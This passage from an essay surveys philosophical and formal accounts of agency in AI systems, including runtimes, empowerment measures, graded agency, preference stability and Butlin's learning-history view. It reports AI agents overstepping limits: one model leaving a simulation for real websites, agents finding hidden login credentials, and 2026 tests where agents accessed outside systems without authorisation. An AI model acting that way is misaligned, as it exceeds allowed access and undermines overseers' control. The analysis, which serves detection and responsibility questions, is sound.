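The adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues is harder to apply. Suppose the user announces that from now on she will read "yes" as "no". A model that switches its answers has responded to a change in what its words do, while one that keeps answering as before is like the rewired thermostat. But the announcement does not change the model's internal settings, so someone could say that the model has followed one fixed rule all along, which maps whole conversations to replies. We could also describe a person as a fixed rule that maps everything she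 has experienced to what she does next. Kenton and colleagues still count people as agents, so it is hard to see why a model that adapts after reading about a change should not count as one too.

On the utility account, whether a model acts depends on whether a goal predicts what it does. The goal "delete the duplicates" can predict a long series of commands, including what the model will try after an error. That goal came from the user's prompt and would change with it, but MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness doesn't depend on where a goal comes from. The measure gives an answer that nobody reads a score of 0 for every goal beyond the text itself, because the model's choices can't affect whether such goals are achieved.

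### The model and the program that runs its tools

A language model can't delete a file by itself, because it produces only text. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems that use tools as having two parts, a learned model and an engineered program called the runtime. They work together in a loop:

1. The runtime writes a prompt that contains the user's goal, descriptions of the tools and the results so far.
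2. The model writes some reasoning and a request to use a tool.
3. The runtime checks the request, carries it out and adds the result to the text.
4. The loop repeats until the runtime's stopping rule applies.

The runtime also stores memories, determines whether to retry after an error and enforces permissions. The paper calls this design "Cartesian agency", after Descartes's division between mind and body, but makes no claim about minds. The term is unrelated to Garrabrant's Cartesian frames.

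Neither the model nor the runtime controls the files alone. Only the runtime has permission to delete them, and it needs the model to identify the duplicates. The model also starts afresh each time it runs, with information about earlier steps only if the runtime puts it in the prompt. A runtime that retries until every duplicate is gone can therefore make the whole system persistent even if the model would have stopped sooner. The model and its runtime together seem to be the best candidate for the agent, judged by control over the world and goals that last through many steps.

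A report of how much agency a model has is misleading if it doesn't describe the model's runtime. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, the same model can be reliable or unstable depending on how the runtime words its prompts, stores its memory and handles errors. A small repair to the runtime can also reveal abilities that earlier tests missed.

Brains are harder to divide. The paper argues that they evolved to control behaviour, that prediction developed to support control, and that dense connections link the circuits for predicting, remembering and moving. Engineers could make AI systems more like brains by training memory and decision rules into the model itself, which would make it harder to say that the agent is only part of the system. Or they could instead limit the model to giving advice and let people decide what to carry out. The model would then act mainly by influencing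 those people, as it does in a conversation.

A different proposal ties agency to control over one's own decision rule. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, call a system autonomous if it works without outside help, and say it has agency only if it can change how it makes decisions while it is running. They distinguish five levels:

| Level | What the system can do while running |
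|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a fixed rule |
| 2 | Adjust its settings and build up memory |
| 3 | Choose among tools and strategies |
| 4 | Rearrange how its tools and components work together |
| 5 | Revise its own goals |

An ordinary thermostat is autonomous but stays at level 1. The model that manages files is at level 3 if it chooses its tools, and at level 4 if it can also rearrange the order in which they pass information to each other. A chatbot with fixed settings is harder to place, because Eslami and Yu put reasoning and memory at level 2 but also say that a system need not control its memory to have agency. Their levels don't measure how much a system can affect, so a system that could rewrite its goals but was connected to nothing would reach level 5 with no empowerment over the outside world.

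### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured the control of systems built on language models without giving the measure any information about their tasks. They wanted to know how much an action reveals about a later state to someone who already knows the current one:

effective empowerment = average over states of I(action; later state | current state)

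The later state is picked at random, with nearer states more likely. The measure uses the system's actual behaviour, so it captures realised control, and a system that always did the same thing in the same state would score 0. The systems in the study avoid this score partly because each run has its own goal, which the measure ignores, so two runs can pass through the same state and then head for different places. This makes the measure similar to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' goal revelation.

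The calculation is difficult with text because many different sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues trained neural networks to distinguish the observation that came later in a run from observations taken from other runs. They compared predictions that used the action with predictions that didn't, and took the difference as an estimate of the action's influence. In small grids and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, they could also calculate the correct value directly. The two methods ranked states similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order.

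Without the instruction to reason before acting, the systems' empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The systems had the same moves available, so the loss came from how they used them.

They then turned to simulated websites and customer-service tasks, and compared empowerment with reward, which was higher for systems that succeeded in fewer steps:

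| Environment | Models compared | How empowerment related to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Software-development, discussion and shop-management sites | 4 | Correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Shopping site | 4 | No clear relation |
| Airline customer service | 3 | Same order, with 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 for models of increasing size |
| Retail customer service | 3 | Reversed |

The correlation across all the websites combined was only 0.39. The study also tested models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, so it is better evidence about the measure than about current systems.

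The exceptions show what the measure leaves out. On the shopping site, the systems had to reason about prices as well as reach the right pages. In retail customer service, where they completed only 3% to 7% of tasks, the smaller models invented invalid commands, and each command produced a different error message, which counted as influence. On the discussion site, one model left the simulation for real websites in 40% of its runs, so it reached many different pages but did poorly at its tasks. These results are stronger evidence against empowerment as a measure of competence than as a measure of agency, because a system that fails its task may still be acting.

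Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could identify important actions. They removed automatic login from the shop-management site, so a system had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o with a memory of one step succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative figure comes from the approximation. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a username alone doesn't give access. Still, the result suggests that someone could detect a system gaining access to new resources without first having to list every way it might do so.

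### Grading agency

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, used empowerment to directly grade the agency of a simulated agent based on active inference, not a language model. The agent starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. It can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it stays there and keeps observing the same thing.

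| Moment | Results the agent can tell apart | Empowerment | Grade of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before its first move | 2 | 1 bit | Intermediate |
| After visiting the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits | High |
| After entering an arm | 1 | 0 | Zero |

At the start, left and right count as one option, because each leads to cheese or a shock with equal probability. After the cue, all three actions have different, predictable results. The agent plans only one step ahead, but it still visits the cue because active inference gives information a value of its own.

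This clearly illustrates how knowledge increases control, but it is a strange way to grade an agent. The same agent goes from intermediate to high agency and then to zero when it gets what it wants, so the grades seem to describe its positions. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that if they measured the control the agent actually uses, an agent that likes cheese would always score 0. They also had to simplify the maze. In the standard version, the agent observes its position as well as the cheese or shock, so left and right have different results from the start and its empowerment is already at the maximum.

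The proposal of Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, measures agency by three features of behaviour instead:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks.
- *Independent operation* is how far it can proceed without asking people for help.
- *Goal persistence* is how well it keeps pursuing a goal by trying new methods when the first ones fail.

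Boddy and Joseph suggest training probes, simple programs that detect a property from a model's internal activity, to score each feature from −1 to 1. Engineers could then adjust the activity to raise or lower a score, and regulators could set limits for different uses. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested this.

None of these features measures what a system can bring about, so a stubborn system with no tools could score the same as one that runs a power station. Goal persistence is close to Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test, since both measure whether a system changes its method to reach the same end. Preference rigidity is a less convincing sign of agency. A thermostat's preferences never change, and listening to advice doesn't make a person less of an agent.

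### Whether language models have stable preferences

A utility function can describe a model's choices only if those choices depend on what the options are. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested this by having 30 models choose between short-term and long-term options over ten time horizons. The researchers reversed the order of the options, changed their labels from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y", and described the situation in eight ways. A model that always picks the first option would fail the test because it would switch to the other option when the order was reversed, much as a robot that always moves right would reach a charger on its right but miss one on its left.

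At some time horizons, most models made almost the same choices whatever the labels. At others, several families of models chose less consistently, and the order of the options also affected their choices. Describing the situation differently changed some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others. This result is harder to interpret because a description can give a good reason to choose differently. For example, someone responsible for a household may have more reason to plan ahead.

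*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gave models everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, then repeated them with the values behind each action stated. Models with more training to follow human preferences generally changed their decisions less, as did larger models in two families, though one small model was an exception. A changed decision is not necessarily a fault, since people sometimes change their minds when someone points out what is at stake.

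These results don't support the claim that language models in general have no preferences, or that they all have stable ones. Stability under new wording is also necessary but not sufficient, because a model could pass every test of it and still have circular preferences, which no utility function can represent.

### Butlin's case for reinforcement learners

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that whether a system acts depends on how it learned. His paper *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour a system has learned to produce in response to some feature of its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good meets this condition. AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs, also meets it, but Butlin thinks that AlexNet, like a heart, is not an agent.

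AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, receiving the correct label after each photograph. Its answers had no effect on which photograph came next. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward, and its outputs affect what it encounters later, so it has to learn which actions lead to good opportunities. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it learned to produce some of its outputs through a process sensitive to their instrumental value in this sense.

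*Q-learning*, one of his main examples, shows how such a process works. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from action a in state s. After each move it adjusts the estimate in proportion to

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received and a′ is the action that looks best in the new state s′. Suppose the five-cell robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the charger in cell 5, all its estimates start at 0, each adjustment is half of this amount and the discount γ is 0.9. The first time it moves right from cell 4, its estimate for that move rises to 0.5. The next time it moves right from cell 3, it gets no reward, but the estimate for that move still rises by half of 0.9 × 0.5, to 0.225. The robot has begun to favour a move because of what the move makes possible.

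Butlin counts such a system as an agent even after its engineers stop its learning, because its history still explains what it does. Kenton and colleagues would instead look for the agent in the robot together with its training. But relying on history also means distinguishing between systems that behave identically. If engineers used supervised learning to copy the robot's behaviour perfectly, Butlin would call the robot an agent and the copy a mimic, even though none of the measures in the table of three settings could distinguish them.

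A language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent on this view. During training its predictions don't affect the text it sees next, so it can't learn to write one word for the sake of a later one. It may produce sentences that a person would write for a reason, but the reason belongs to the people who wrote the training text.

Many models then undergo reinforcement learning, and the result of Butlin's test depends on what counts as one action. Suppose people rate a model's complete answers and it learns to get higher ratings. If each answer is a single action, nothing the model does affects its next input, and Butlin says that systems trained on problems of this kind are generally not agents. If each word is an action, earlier words change what the model reads before it writes later ones, so it can learn their instrumental value. Training on long tasks with tools avoids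 this problem because the model sees the result of each command before choosing the next.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of the environment may act for reasons. In his earlier paper, he imagines a chatbot that predicts how a user would respond to each possible message, evaluates the conversations that could follow and chooses accordingly. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of every agent is the ability to model what would follow from different actions. That would exclude the Q-learning robot, which learns that moving right is good without representing where it leads.

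### Intentions and interests of one's own

Other philosophers think that action requires more than learned sensitivity to results. Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) discusses Michael Bratman's view that an intention is a commitment that limits what a person later considers. Someone who intends to fly to Rome on Friday, for example, stops looking at Friday concerts in London. Ferreira observes that a language model can reason fluently without keeping any commitment for long.

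A runtime could supply some of what is missing by saving a plan and returning it to the model at every step. If the plan led the model to pass over alternatives it would otherwise have chosen, and the model dropped the plan when the reason for it was gone, the plan would do much of what Bratman thinks intentions do. A condition about function alone therefore gives no reason to exclude every AI system, though someone who believes that intentions must be conscious would not count the plan as one.

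One objection to saying that a language model acts is that it has no interests, so nothing is at stake for it. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent's norms to be its own, but engineers choose what a model's training rewards. Butlin answers that a history of learning can create standards of success, much as natural selection gives the heart the function of pumping blood. He accepts that an effect isn't a function just because it helps a thing last. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function.

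Defenders of Butlin can add that no animal chose what evolution selected either. But a bacterium that fails to find food dies, while a model that fails to delete a file keeps running. This difference is a good reason to doubt that failure is bad for the model, but a weaker reason to deny that the model tried to delete the file.

### Acting, having a goal and being responsible

During tests in 2026, AI agents accessed outside systems without authorisation. Asking whether an AI system "did it" in such a case combines three questions that can have different answers.

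Whether the system acted is the easiest question to answer under most of the formal accounts. If its commands changed another computer, and it chose later commands based on that computer's responses, it had both empowerment and plasticity.

If an AI system enters a computer outside its test environment, judging whether it had a goal requires evidence about what it would have done in other circumstances. If it would have stayed out once that computer could no longer help with its task, entering was probably a means to an end. If it would have gone in anyway, it may have valued access for its own sake or followed a habit. A system that reaches a real website by mistake while looking for the simulated one can have similar effects without any goal of leaving the test.

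Responsibility depends on further facts about people and institutions. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, counts an agent as morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it. A dog that bites a postman has acted, and probably had a goal, but we usually hold the owner responsible. Ferreira distinguishes the owner of an AI system, who can shut it down, from the principal, on whose behalf it acts. The principal is responsible for what the system does while the principal's authorisation is in force, and the owner is responsible if there is no principal. Ferreira also writes that a system can "lose agency" if it does more than it had permission to do. This confuses agency with permission, since a burglar acts without permission.
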